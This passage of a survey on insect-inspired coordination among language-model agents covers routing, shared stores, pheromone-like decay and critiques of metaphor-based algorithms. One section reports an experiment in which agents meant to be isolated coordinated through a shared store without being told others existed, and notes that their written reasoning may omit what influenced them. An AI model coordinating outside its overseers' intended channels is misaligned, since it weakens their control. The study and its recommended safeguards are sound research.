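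With three agents running different small open models, DEALS averaged 66.5% accuracy across three benchmarks, compared with 57.8% for the best rival system. Skill mattered a great deal in this group, where accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 44.3% with V = 0 to 73.6% with V = 80.

Much of that gain came from sending work to Qwen, the strongest of the three models at mathematics. At V = 80, the agent running Qwen gave about 99% of the final answers. A group of three Qwen agents scored 71.4%, only three fewer correct answers out of 140 than the mixed group. The mixed group had learned which member to rely on, but there is little sign that the other two added anything.

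DEALS also completed 4.7 to 22.7 times as many tasks per minute as AgentNet, a system in which agents ask a language model where to send each task. But AgentNet handled one task at a time, while each DEALS agent could handle nine, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the routing rule. Every agent in the tests was also a neighbour of every other, so a central scheduler could have used the same information. The largest group had only seven agents.

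Huang and colleagues did not test DEALS against an insect-inspired rule or a bidding system. They did compare it with GPTSwarm, but despite its name, that system learns which agents to connect and combines their answers by majority vote. A threshold version of DEALS would be simple to build, using the number of waiting tasks as the stimulus s and lowering the threshold θ after each verified success. Comparing it with DEALS and an auction, using the same models and the same limit on simultaneous tasks, would show whether the threshold rule is less accurate and how many messages it saves.

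## Shared marks among language-model agents

In DEALS, agents pass tasks directly to one another. Agents can also coordinate as ants do, by leaving marks in a shared place for others to find. A language-model agent works in steps, using tools such as commands for reading and writing files, so a note one agent saves can guide another's next step. Several research groups have built systems on this principle. Another group found that agents use one another's notes even when nobody has told them other agents exist.

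### What replaces the ground and the pheromone

An ant trail needs marks, a surface that holds them, and a way for old marks to fade. For language-model agents, the surface is a file space, database or memory that several agents can read and write. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists shared documents, code repositories, comments on shared work and task queues as examples.

| | Ant trail | Ant colony optimisation | Language-model agents |
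|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Ground | Links on a map | Shared store |
| Mark | Pheromone | Number on a link | Entry or score |
| Fading | Evaporation | A share removed each round | Decay or expiry rule, if there is one |
| Response | More ants take the stronger branch | A formula gives the odds | The model reads the mark and decides |

One ant's mark has little effect. If both branches of a fork are unmarked and k = 20, adding one unit of pheromone to one branch raises its share of the ants from 50% to about 52%. But an entry in a shared store can be a full sentence, such as "The March figures are in pounds, not dollars", and the first agent that reads it may change its work completely. Language-model agents can therefore act on a discovery without positive feedback, but one false entry can mislead them just as fast.

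A sentence also can't weaken gradually as pheromone does, because it is either in an agent's prompt or not. To imitate fading, programmers usually attach a number to the sentence, reduce it over time, and remove the sentence when the number gets too small.

Contributors who leave sentences as marks can produce a lot of material that doesn't fit together. Heylighen and four colleagues reported in November 2026 that about 40 anonymous people had written a story and a discussion paper by adding to a shared text. The results were creative and varied but not very coherent. The researchers suggest allowing more time for revision and using "metamarks", marks that guide later contributions.

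Paredes García, who warned that old traces in a database keep prompting action, adds an example from a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep and that charges a fee for each change. An expired task may still be marked "open" because nobody has paid to close it. One remedy is to reduce the payment for a task over time. An ant trail evaporates on its own, but reducing the payment on a blockchain may itself incur a fee. If a task pays $100 at first and $10 less each day, an agent that needs $35 to cover its costs would stop responding after six days, while one that needs only $15 would respond for two days more.

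### Agents that repair a shared schedule

Rodriguez (2026), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay*, had agents complete a timetable for meeting rooms over five days, divided into 20 two-hour blocks. The easy version had 3 rooms and 20 meetings, with 70% already in place. The hard version had 5 rooms and 60 meetings, with 30% in place. Agents solved a timetable if they placed every meeting within 50 rounds without double-booking anyone.

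A program gives each block a score for how bad it is, which Rodriguez calls pressure:

P = gaps + 2 × double-bookings + 0.5 × variance in room use

Here "gaps" is the share of empty slots. A block with 25% of its slots empty, three double-bookings and a variance of 0.1 scores 0.25 + 6 + 0.05 = 6.3. Agents look at one block at a time and propose changes. The program tries each proposal on a copy of the timetable and keeps it only if the score falls. For example, it would accept a change that removed one double-booking but raised the share of empty slots to 35%, because the score would drop to 4.4.

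The pressure that Rodriguez compares to pheromone works more like the termites' half-built nest. The program calculates the pressure score from the timetable itself, so the state of the work prompts the next step, and the signal disappears when an agent fixes the fault. Pressure also draws agents to problems, whereas an ant trail leads ants to food that others have found.

The system also has marks closer to pheromone. It saves successful changes and shows them to agents as examples. It also turns rejected changes into advice, such as "TIP: Schedule meetings in Room A", because small models had trouble following instructions about what to avoid. Each saved item has a weight that falls by 5% a round, and the program deletes it when the weight drops below 0.1. If the weight starts at 1, deletion takes 45 rounds, so a tip from the start of a 50-round run would last almost to the end.

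Rodriguez proves that the system must settle if each accepted change improves one block by more than it could harm all the others combined. If a change lowers its own block's score by 1 (lower is better) but could raise each of the other 19 by 0.1, the total could rise by 0.9 and the guarantee fails. In the timetable test, the program counted double-bookings only within a block, so changing one block never affected another's score. The proof also assumes that the agents keep finding improvements, but they often failed to do so on hard timetables.

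All the methods in the comparison used the same small Qwen models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The table gives the share of the 90 timetables at each difficulty level that each method solved.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared timetable with scores | 86.7% | 43.3% | 15.6% | 48.5% |
| Agents in conversation | 33.3% | 0% | 0% | 11.1% |
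| One agent that always works on the worst block | 4.4% | 0% | 0% | 1.5% |
| Blocks in fixed order | 1.1% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Blocks at random | 1.1% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |

The method in the third row, which Rodriguez calls hierarchical control, was a weak baseline. When its proposal failed, the same block was still the worst, so it chose that block again. In 180 of its 270 runs, it made no accepted changes. A manager that tried another block after a few failures might have done much better.

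The conversation method was also at a disadvantage because its agents discussed one block per round, while Rodriguez's shared-timetable method worked on several. The shared-timetable method used about 617,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt, compared with 161,000 for conversation. Token use per solved timetable was closer, at 1.27 million for the shared timetable and 1.45 million for conversation.

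Coordination between agents probably does not explain the high score. Using the shared-timetable method, a single agent, which could respond only to its own earlier changes, solved 25 of 30 easy timetables. Two agents solved 28, and four solved 25.

The test of evaporation was also inconclusive. The full system solved 29 of 30 easy timetables, and the system without decay solved 26. A gap at least this large would arise by chance about a third of the time (p = 0.35). A version that lacked decay, saved examples and a rest period for recently changed blocks solved 27, one more than the version that lacked only decay. Rodriguez did not repeat the test on harder timetables, where there was more room for improvement.

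According to Rodriguez, decay helps because blocks changed early would otherwise keep a high rating and look finished when they weren't. But the published rule chooses blocks by their pressure, and the formula for pressure does not include that rating. The results fit a simpler explanation, that agents did well because they could try changes to several blocks at once and keep only those that passed a check. The system is a promising way to organise repairs, but the results are not yet evidence for artificial pheromone.

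### Routing questions around broken agents

AntNet adjusts its routing tables according to how long its ants take. *StigmergyRouter* (Du, Zhao and Huang, 2026) applies a similar idea to sending questions to specialised agents. The router groups questions by meaning and stores artificial pheromone values for each group. It updates these values from "heartbeats", lightweight signals about how the agents' work is going, so people don't have to label the right agent for each question. It also avoids an extra call to a language model for every routing decision.

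Du and colleagues tested the router on questions that require facts from several passages, school mathematics problems and news articles to summarise. Each trial had 150 queries, and they repeated the trials with 10 random seeds. The baseline matched each query to a specialist by meaning and had a backup procedure for failures. The version of StigmergyRouter they compared it with used the same kind of matching and added pheromone.

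When the mathematics agent failed, the pheromone version avoided it 95.7% of the time, against 83.5% for the baseline, so it chose the failed agent about a quarter as often. Overall, it chose the correct specialist slightly less often, 89.5% of the time against 92.7%, but its average task score was higher, 0.387 against 0.369. This could happen if the specialist counted as correct was sometimes the one that had failed.

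Du and colleagues recommend StigmergyRouter as an extra layer that helps when agents fail, not as the best router for general use. The comparison supports this but does not separate the effect of fading from that of simply keeping a record of recent failures.

### Building on devices that others left

In SwarmWorld, a simulation that Pal, Wang and Buehler published in August 2026, agents leave working devices for others to find. Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026) describes hundreds of initially identical language-model agents in a world with materials and a fixed set of actions. The agents design devices and write their control programs. After the researchers remove the agents, a simulator tests whether the devices work under disturbances that the agents have never seen, so an agent can't succeed by describing its device well.

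Agents mostly began to reuse a technology after seeing an existing device rather than hearing about it from another agent. This is sematectonic stigmergy, in which the work itself guides later workers. The agents could also read and rerun the device's control program, so they could learn much more from it than a termite can from a pillar.

The researchers compared shared societies with the best results from agents that worked alone. The societies produced a wider and more resilient range of devices, but isolated agents remained competitive when the goal was the single best device. Downes (2026), in *SwarmWorld*, quotes the researchers' conclusion that interaction helps most when success depends on building and maintaining a whole set of technologies.

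Working alone can be enough for a group of agents to find one excellent device. If each of 100 isolated agents has a 2% chance of making one, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Sharing could even reduce this chance if agents copied the same early design. However, one agent's success isn't enough when the goal is a full set of devices that have to keep working.

Agents also took on different roles that nobody had assigned, such as exploring, building and maintaining. Theraulaz and colleagues had produced specialists from identical simulated workers by lowering a worker's threshold for a task as it practised that task. SwarmWorld's agents could specialise for other reasons, since they saw different parts of the world and could read what others had left. The resulting network had separate groups of related technologies, linked by a few agents and devices.

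### The cost of a language-model ant

SwarmWorld's agents had to write programs, which no simple ant rule can do. In *LLM-Powered Swarms*, by contrast, Rahman, Schranz and Hayat (2025) asked language models to carry out rules that ordinary software already handles well. They used OpenAI's Swarm framework and a cloud-based GPT model.

Rahman and colleagues' first test was Boids, a classic simulation of flocking. Each simulated bird keeps its distance from its neighbours, moves towards their average position, and matches their speed and direction. In the language-model version, each bird sent three prompts per time step, one for each rule. They ran the simulation 30 times with 3 birds and 5 steps per run, using 1,350 prompts in total.

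The ordinary program finished in 3.53 seconds. The language-model version took 1,054 seconds, about 300 times as long, and its birds were worse at staying together and keeping their distance from one another. Each prompt took about 0.8 seconds. A flock of 100 birds updating ten times a second would need 3,000 answers every second.

The language-model version seemed to do better in the second test, a small ant colony problem with one short path and one long path. Over 18 rounds, it chose the short path 52% of the time in the early phase and 100% in the late phase, while the ordinary version went from 61% to 73%. But the prompt divided the run into phases and told the model to explore at first and then favour the path with the better ratio of pheromone to distance. With an earlier prompt that gave only basic information about the paths, the model did not explore at all.

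The ordinary version had no instruction to finish exploring by round 18. When Rahman and colleagues gave it more time, it chose the short path about 98% of the time by round 200. Its 30 runs of 500 rounds took 10.25 seconds in total, while the language-model version took 1,618 seconds for 30 runs of 18 rounds. One of the language-model version's three prompts asked the model to apply evaporation, a step ordinary software performs with one multiplication per path.

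Faster models will shorten these times, but a language model still does far more computing than the rule requires. The results are a good reason not to use one for arithmetic. They count less against systems like Rodriguez's, where ordinary code handles the scores and decay and the model only proposes changes. Rahman and colleagues suggest a similar division, with language models making high-level decisions and conventional algorithms doing the fast work, or the reverse.

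### A store that nobody described as shared

The designers of all these systems intended agents to respond to a shared environment. But in July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another coordinated through shared infrastructure. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) ran a small experiment to test when agents will use one another's work without any suggestion that other agents exist.

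Each run, called a world, had four agents. Two held halves of one calculation, and the other two had separate problems that they could solve alone. In one world, for example, the first agent had to add up the digits of 861298 and multiply the sum by a value called C_A, which it did not have. The second had to add up the digits of 659838 to get C_A, then multiply it by C_B, the first agent's digit sum. The digit sums are 34 and 39, so each agent needed the other's sum to reach the correct answer, 1,326.

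The agents could list the names of entries in a store, read an entry, write one, or submit an answer. Their instructions described the store as "a persistent key/value store attached to this workspace" that saved them from repeating intermediate work. The instructions did not mention other agents or sharing. Entries carried no author's name. Each agent had up to 20 steps, and its instructions included the words "check your workspace again before submitting".

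In the example, all four agents listed the store, found it empty, and wrote down their own results. The two agents with halves listed the store again, saw a new entry named after the value they needed, and read it. They checked the store once more and both submitted 1,326.

The other two agents show that an agent can read an entry without trusting it. Both saved their answers under the name "eighth_term", so the second answer, 77, replaced the first, 52. When the first agent looked up its entry and found 77, it noted that the value was wrong and submitted 52. It could check the entry against its own calculation, which an ant can't do with a pheromone mark.

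Abrahamsson and colleagues tested nine models, usually in 50 worlds each, with four copies of the same model in every world. They recorded whether at least one of the four agents read an entry that another had written (access) and whether both agents with halves submitted the right answer (joint success).

A second researcher in the same group then rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol, without using the original software or seeing the original results. The table compares the original with the replication that used the same wording. The totals vary because the researchers excluded worlds in which an agent with half of the calculation gave unusable replies or lost its connection.

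| Model | Access, original | Access, replication | Joint success, original | Joint success, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50 of 50 | Too few usable worlds | 34 of 50 | Too few usable worlds |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 of 40 | 50 of 50 | 30 of 40 | 39 of 50 |
| GPT-5 nano | 45 of 49 | 42 of 50 | 15 of 49 | 8 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 26 of 49 | 7 of 28 | 12 of 49 | 1 of 28 |
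| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6 of 96 | 4 of 47 | 1 of 96 | 0 of 47 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 of 100 | 0 of 49 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

More capable models did not coordinate more often. GPT-5 nano, the smallest OpenAI model in the test, read other agents' entries in nearly every world, while Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. Claude Haiku 4.5 read them in every usable world, but Claude Sonnet 5, a higher-tier model from the same company, almost never did.

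The main difference was whether the agents wrote anything down. In the original experiment, at least one of the two agents with halves wrote to the store in every usable world for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 nano. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 9 of 50 worlds, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 1 of 50 and Gemini 3.7 Flash in none of 100. Nearly all groups looked in the store, but there was often nothing to find. Across both experiments, when an agent saw another's entry in a list, it went on to read it in 493 of 501 worlds.

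To confirm that the low-scoring models could use a partner's result, Abrahamsson and colleagues put the needed values in the store before the agents started. Gemini 3.7 Flash then reached joint success in all 50 worlds in both versions of the experiment. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 48 worlds in the first version and all 50 in the second.

### A private store and a missing instruction

The researchers ran another test in both versions of the experiment, with the agents taking their steps in rounds. They gave each agent a private store but kept the instructions and commands the same. They also tried deleting the instruction to check the workspace again. The table gives GPT-6 Astra's counts out of 50 worlds, with the original first and the replication second.

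| Store and instruction | Access | Joint success | An agent with half wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, with the instruction | 50, 50 | 49, 47 | 50, 50 |
| Shared, without it | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 28, 23 |
| Private, with the instruction | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 50, 50 |
| Private, without it | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 27, 20 |

With the instruction in place, making the store private cut joint success from 49 and 47 worlds to none. The agents still wrote down their results and used the store more than before, repeatedly checking for a value that never arrived. Because nothing else had changed, this is strong evidence that the agents had succeeded by reading one another's entries.

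Deleting the instruction had almost the same effect on success, although the store was still shared. Every agent with half of the calculation looked in the store at its first step, when the store was empty, and its partner usually wrote there one step later. With the instruction, 99 of 100 agents in the original and 97 of 100 in the replication looked again after the partner had written, but none did without it. Without the instruction, some agents had already submitted an answer by then, and others kept working without looking again. About three-quarters of the agents also stopped writing down their results.

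Ants meet pheromone as they walk, but a language-model agent learns what is in a shared store only when it uses a command to look. A mark that appears just after the agent looks may have no effect. Designers who want agents to coordinate through a store therefore have to decide when agents look as well as what they write.

Other models responded differently. For GPT-5.4 mini, deleting the instruction reduced access from 33 to 11 of 50 worlds in the original but hardly changed the amount of writing. Claude Sonnet 5 agents showed almost no coordination even with the instruction. In the worlds with a shared store and the instruction, only about one in ten of its agents with halves wrote a result. If partners write independently, both would do so in about one world in a hundred, which fits the model's 0 and 1 joint successes in 50 worlds.

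### How firm the replication is

The main pattern held up well in the replication, but the size of the effect depended on technical details. GPT-5.4 mini's access rate was 28 percentage points lower than in the original. GPT-5.4 lost 49 of 50 worlds because it often put several commands in one reply, which the software rejected. It did not do this in the original, where requests went through a different service.

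The same problem affected GPT-5.4 mini in the private-store test. In the worlds with a shared store and the instruction, 87 of its 173 rejected replies began with a command to write an entry. Rejecting these replies removed many of the agents that were about to leave an entry for their partners. In the replication's surviving worlds, deleting the instruction made no clear difference to this model.

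Before using the original wording, the second researcher had tried a new version of the task and instructions. GPT-6 Astra read another agent's entry less often, in 41 of 50 worlds, and reached joint success in 13. All 50 of Claude Haiku 4.5's worlds were unusable, mostly because the model wrote a few words before its command, which the software did not allow for. Some settings had also changed, so the new wording may not explain the whole drop.

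GPT-5 nano had access in 17 worlds of that version, but mostly by accident. Its agents chose common names for their entries, such as "calc" and "temp", and overwrote one another's work. In 61 of 76 reads, an agent looked for its own earlier entry and got another agent's value. Counting only reads of names that the reader had not used itself reduces the total from 17 worlds to 2.

To guard against bias, the two researchers exchanged digital fingerprints of their plans and data before comparing results. They did not fully follow the planned order in the main experiment, because the original researcher collected most of the data for the original version after seeing some early results from the reworded version. The private-store test and the test of the deleted instruction followed the planned order in both versions, so their results are firmer.

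The experiment was also small, and its tasks made coordination unusually easy. Each task named the value that the agent lacked, and agents tended to save values under those names. Of 615 reads of another agent's entry in the original experiment, 396 used a name from the tasks. Agents working on longer, less uniform projects might not recognise what an entry is for. Abrahamsson and colleagues also did not test groups that mixed different models.

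### Reading an entry and writing for a reader

The experiment shows that agents read one another's entries and that this changed their answers, but not that they meant to communicate. An agent may save a result for its own later use, and another may find it while looking up a value mentioned in its own task.

Agents wrote about the same amount whether the store was shared or private. Abrahamsson and colleagues take this as evidence that agents were keeping notes for themselves. The evidence is weak, however, because an agent could not tell at the start which kind of store it had, so an agent writing for others would also have written in both cases.

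In the original experiment, 381 agents with halves read an entry by another agent. Only 21 mentioned another worker, process or person anywhere in their written reasoning. Fourteen were Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, one of which wrote that a value "should be in the cache from another worker". None of the 100 GPT-6 Astra agents mentioned anyone else, although that model coordinated most reliably.

Of the 21 mentions, 20 came before the agent had seen any entry by another agent. The idea of a partner therefore seems to have come from the wording of the task, which clearly had a missing half, rather than from the store. Written reasoning can leave out what influenced an agent, so an agent may have had an intention it did not mention. Settling the question would take an experiment that varies what writers know about who can read their entries.

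People who run such systems can reduce unplanned coordination without settling that question. Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend giving each agent a separate store unless sharing is intended, and using separate sets of names and a log of who wrote each entry where agents do share. The log would show when an agent reads another's work, as long as it excludes cases like GPT-5 nano's, in which an agent looks up its own entry and finds that another agent has replaced it. A model's habit of not writing is a poor safeguard, since Gemini 3.7 Flash never wrote a result in the original experiment but used its partner's whenever one was available.

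## Objections to the insect analogy

A programmer could explain the shared-store experiment without mentioning ants, and some computer scientists think most insect-inspired work would be clearer without the analogy. Another objection is that colony members are close relatives with little reason to deceive one another, and their problems may differ from an engineer's in important ways.

### Old methods with new names

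A metaheuristic, such as ant colony optimisation, is a general scheme for building programs that search for good solutions without guaranteeing the best one. Sörensen (2013), in *Metaheuristics*, argues that many newer schemes are standard ideas renamed to fit a metaphor from nature or society, with almost nothing else added.

His main example is harmony search, which supposedly imitates jazz musicians. A "harmony" is a candidate solution, and a "note" is the value of one variable. In 2010 Weyland showed that the method is a special case of an evolution strategy, a search method from 1973 that makes random changes to solutions and keeps the better ones. Harmony search therefore can't outperform the best version of that strategy. Two years later, a Google Scholar search for "harmony search" returned almost 3,000 results, up from about 500. INFORMS's *When Optimization Meets Clickbait* attributes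 the reported successes to poor testing, such as comparing a new method only with other metaphor-based ones.

More than 90 researchers signed an open letter in 2022 asking journal editors to stop publishing such papers. Camacho-Villalón, Stützle and Dorigo (2026), in *Beyond metaphors*, write that the letter did not reverse the trend and that the literature now contains over 500 of these algorithms. *A Review on Influx of Bio-Inspired Algorithms* (2025) also questions whether many of them are new.

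These critics don't reject every metaphor. Camacho-Villalón and his co-authors count ant colony optimisation among the truly novel methods. One of those co-authors, Marco Dorigo, invented it and so isn't a neutral judge, but Sörensen also accepts that it added new ideas.

### A moth algorithm taken apart

*Exposing the grey wolf, moth-flame, whale, firefly, bat, and antlion algorithms* (Camacho-Villalón, Dorigo and Stützle, 2022) compares six popular algorithms with older methods, one component at a time. The moth-flame algorithm, published in 2015, had more than 2,300 citations by June 2022.

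According to its inventor, moths fly straight by keeping a constant angle to the moon, and near a lamp the same habit makes them spiral. In the algorithm, a "moth" is a current solution and a "flame" is the best solution that one of the moths has found so far. The program ranks both and pairs the best moth with the best flame, the second with the second, and so on. Each moth then moves to

x′ = g + φ|g − x|

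where x is the moth's present value, g is the flame's, and φ is a random multiplier equal to e^δ cos(2πδ). The random number δ lies between −1 and 1 at the start of the search and between −2 and 1 by the end. Suppose the moth is at 2 and the flame at 10. If δ = −0.5, φ is about −0.61 and the moth moves to 5.1. If δ = −1, φ is about 0.37 and it moves to 12.9.

The older method is particle swarm optimisation, which dates from 1995. Its "particles" are candidate solutions that move in response to good solutions found earlier. With one term set to zero, a later version of it uses the rule

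x′ = g + φ(g − x)

Camacho-Villalón and colleagues conclude that the moth-flame algorithm is a variant of this version that chooses g differently. They know of no particle swarm algorithm that pairs solutions in exactly the same way, but evolutionary algorithms had long used rankings, and a particle swarm algorithm from 2011 used them to weight each neighbour's influence.

They also argue convincingly that the moth analogy contributed nothing useful. If each moth stayed with its own flame, as a real moth stays at a lamp, it could get stuck near a mediocre solution. The inventor therefore paired moths and flames by rank and gradually reduced the number of flames. With 31 moths, there are 31 flames at the start, 16 halfway through and 1 at the end. The search works because these rules prevent the behavior the analogy is based on.

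The claim that the two methods are the same is less exact. The moth algorithm is closely related to the older particle algorithm, but their rules differ. When φ = 1 and g = 10, both rules move a solution from 2 to 18. However, a solution that starts at 18 stays there under the moth rule but moves to 2 under the particle rule. The moth rule also allows a negative multiplier, which the particle rule does not.

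Camacho-Villalón, Dorigo and Stützle (2022) show in *An analysis of why cuckoo search does not bring any novel ideas* that cuckoo search, without its step for mixing solutions, is identical to an evolution strategy from 1981. The mixing step comes from differential evolution, a method published in 1997. Cuckoo behavior also has no counterpart to the step that makes the search work, because cuckoos have no way to select the best eggs for the next generation.

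### Testing whether two algorithms behave alike

Fister, Hozjan and colleagues (2026), in *Framework for identifying the equivalence between Nature-Inspired Metaheuristics*, reply that the situation is "not so black and white" and that a statement such as "the bat algorithm is particle swarm optimisation" needs evidence about how the programs behave as well as a comparison of their formulas.

Fister and colleagues ran one algorithm on a simple bowl-shaped function, recorded how its solutions moved and improved, and tuned other algorithms to reproduce the record. They then scored how closely the records matched, with 1 meaning the same pattern, and required a score of 0.99 for equivalence. The bat algorithm averaged 0.96 when it imitated particle swarm optimisation, but particle swarm optimisation averaged only 0.73 when it imitated the bat algorithm. Fister and colleagues therefore do not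 accept that the two are equivalent in general, though they say the two can behave equivalently if the user switches off two parts of the bat algorithm and allows a wider range of settings for the particle swarm.

This standard is so strict that failing it does not show an algorithm is new. A simplified version of particle swarm optimisation would usually fail too, since it averaged 0.986 when it imitated the original. Fister and colleagues also concede much of the critics' case by concluding that the metaphors are "only seemingly related" to how the programs work.

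The charge that insect metaphors only rename existing techniques is fair against many general-purpose optimisers, but it fits Nakrani and Tovey's server method poorly. Sörensen quotes a 1997 joke by Fred Glover, who coined the word "metaheuristic", that it was surprising nobody had yet based a method on bees, and lists Nakrani and Tovey's work as the first to do so. But their method moves real servers between queues, and they tested it against other ways of doing that job.

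### The artificial bee colony

This objection applies more strongly to the artificial bee colony algorithm. According to *Selecting Decision Variables for Artificial Bee Colony using a Self-adaptive Variable Matrix*, Karaboga designed it for problems in which each variable has a lower and an upper limit. The algorithm allocates only computing effort, not real agents, by giving better solutions more attempts at improvement.

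A bee changes one variable of its solution, x, by comparing it with the same variable in another solution, y:

x′ = x + φ(x − y)

Here φ is a random number between −1 and 1. If x = 4, y = 6 and φ = 0.5, the new value is 3. The bee keeps the change if it improves the solution.

Each part of the artificial bee colony algorithm has a precedent. Differential evolution already changed solutions using the difference between two others. Genetic algorithms had chosen solutions with probability proportional to quality since the 1970s, much as the onlooker bees do. The scouts amount to random restarts. The combination may be distinctive, including the rule that a bee abandons a solution after a set number of failed attempts to improve it.

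Researchers can test the parts of an algorithm separately to find out which ones matter. Aydın (2015), in *Composite artificial bee colony algorithms*, did this with 31 components and used the results to build new variants. Sörensen recommends this kind of research, and its value doesn't depend on whether real bees behave the same way.

Camacho-Villalón and colleagues would go further and let software choose the components, test the combinations and tune their settings. Habanero used a similar approach to design behaviours for robots that mark the floor. With this approach, a component inspired by ants has to improve the results to be included.

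### The mechanism without the insects

Even a method that was new when it appeared may not need its insect vocabulary. Sörensen describes the pheromone in ant colony optimisation as a memory structure that holds a measure of each element's value. The update rule can be rewritten to show what that measure is. If R is the total pheromone that ants add to a link in one round, the rule is

τ ← (1 − ρ)τ + R

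Multiplying both sides by ρ and writing s for ρτ gives

s ← (1 − ρ)s + ρR

This is a running average of R in which the latest round has weight ρ. When ρ = 0.5 and a link's pheromone rises from 2 units to 2.5, as in the earlier example, s rises from 1 to 1.25.

The restatement also makes it easier to notice a design choice in R, which combines a link's quality with its popularity because it is the total reward from all the ants that used the link. If nine ants each add 1 unit to one link and a single ant adds 2 units to another, the first link gains 9 units and the second gains 2, although the second earned twice as much per use. A program meant only to estimate quality would divide R by the number of uses, which would remove the advantage a link gains from being popular.

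Computing also has an older description of shared stores. In the 1970s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built Hearsay-II, a speech-recognition program in which separate modules wrote guesses about sounds, words and phrases on a shared "blackboard". Each module responded when something it could use appeared there. In the 1980s, David Gelernter developed Linda, a way for programs to coordinate through a "tuple space". One program puts a record, or tuple, into the space, and another reads or removes a tuple that matches a pattern. The two programs don't need to know about each other or run at the same time.

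Unlike an ant trail, Linda lets a program read and remove a tuple in a single step, so two workers can't claim the same task, which could happen with Kalra and Martinoli's threshold robots. Linda also lets a program wait until a matching tuple appears. This might have helped the GPT-6 Astra agents that checked an empty store and never saw what their partners wrote later. The wait would need a time limit, because agents with private stores would otherwise wait forever.

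Biology adds hypotheses about feedback. Neither a blackboard nor a tuple space has to make old entries fade, discourage workers from joining a crowded task, or let supporters of one option inhibit supporters of another. Insects do all of these things, and a designer can test each one by comparing a system with and without it. Biology can also supply the starting formula. In *Ant Colony Optimization*, Dorigo, Birattari and Stützle (2006) name a model of real ants' choices as the main inspiration for their method.

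These hypotheses have a mixed record. Cross-inhibition helped robot swarms agree when some messages were corrupted. But when Hunt and colleagues had robots avoid renewing strong marks, much as black garden ants do, the robots covered less ground in the long run. Designers would do well to describe their programs in ordinary computing terms and credit insects as the source of the ideas they tested.

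### Honest signals and separate owners

The insect analogy often brings with it the assumption that agents advertise honestly, and removing the insect terms does not remove that assumption. Honeybees have good reason to be honest, because a worker rarely has offspring and her genes reach the next generation mainly through the queen's offspring. If she sends nestmates to a poor patch, the colony has less food for raising her relatives, and she gains nothing.

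According to a rule William Hamilton published in 1964, an act that lowers the helper's reproductive success by c and raises a relative's by b can spread by natural selection if rb > c, where r measures how closely the two are related. By the same rule, misleading a relative can spread only if the deceiver gains more than r times what the relative loses.

Close kinship alone does not prevent conflict. If a queen mates with k males that father equal shares of the workers, the average relatedness between workers is

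r = 1/4 + 1/(2k)

Even a bee colony relies on enforcement where its members' interests diverge. The average relatedness between workers is 0.75 if their queen mated with one male but only 0.30 if she mated with ten, and honeybee queens usually mate with at least that many. Workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. With ten fathers in the colony, a worker is related by 0.25 to the queen's sons but by only 0.15, on average, to another worker's sons. In 1989 Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher reported that honeybee workers remove eggs laid by other workers.

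Agents with different owners have much more to gain from false signals. In a possible version of the server method, clients would report how valuable their own requests are, and notes about more valuable requests would stay on the board longer. If two clients had equally valuable queues and servers posted notes about them equally often, but one client tripled its reported value, its notes would last three times as long. Three-quarters of the servers that pick a note at random would then choose its queue.

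Bees have a safeguard that such a system could copy. Scouts inspect a nest site before dancing for it, so a misleading dance would attract visitors but few new dancers. Likewise, servers could post notes based only on their own earnings. But each server that believed a false note would lose about five minutes changing applications, and the client could keep attracting new servers. The robot experiments with corrupted messages don't show how well a swarm would cope, because they used a constant bias, while an owner can change its messages whenever that benefits it.

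Without shared interests, designers need some mixture of verification, reputation and payment. Suppose a false claim earns its owner g, the operator checks a fraction p of claims, and the owner keeps the gain even if caught. A fine F then makes lying unprofitable on average if

pF > g

If an owner gains $20 from a false claim, the fine has to exceed $200 when the operator checks one claim in ten, or $40 when it checks half of them. Owners also have to leave a deposit, because a dishonest one could otherwise disappear without paying the fine.

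Reputation requires a lasting identity. Pheromone marks and unsigned entries in a store don't identify who left them, and an owner who can easily open new accounts can abandon a bad record. The record must also be based on checked results, as the success rates in DEALS were. Payment works best when it depends on the work done rather than the work promised, though this also requires someone to judge the result.

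The objection is weaker when one organisation owns all the agents, but common ownership alone does not give the agents a shared interest. If a company scores each agent by the number of tasks it wins, an agent can raise its score by overstating its ability. The company has to reward agents for the group's results to recreate the shared interest that bees have in their colony.

### When similar problems need different solutions

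Honest agents with a common goal may still do badly with an insect's method. In the 2018 talk that Georgia Tech reported, Tovey cited slime mould, an amoeba-like organism that grows links between pieces of food. Researchers placed food in the positions of Japanese cities, and the mould formed a network that nearly matched the real railways. Tovey admired the result but said classical algorithms do the job better.

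The report of the talk gives no figures for this comparison. The match with the railways doesn't measure the mould's performance either, because mountains and history also shaped those lines. But classical methods are clearly better for some network problems. Using exact methods from the 1950s, a computer can almost instantly find the shortest set of direct links connecting a few dozen points.

Tovey said that classical methods are "about 10 billion times better" than methods that imitate ants at finding the best paths through a system that doesn't change.

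Insects' solutions reflect limits that a computer may not have. Bees settle for equal yields per forager, for example, while a company with complete records could calculate the best division directly. Tovey argues that every living creature must be very good at solving a number of problems, or it would have died out, but survival shows only that the animal as a whole does well enough. Army ants have survived even though some of them walk in circles until they die.

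These differences are a reason to check how closely an engineering problem matches the insects' problem before copying their solution. Web hosting resembles nectar collection in several ways that the travelling salesman problem does not.

| | Collecting nectar | Hosting websites | Travelling salesman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do conditions change during the work? | Yes | Yes | No |
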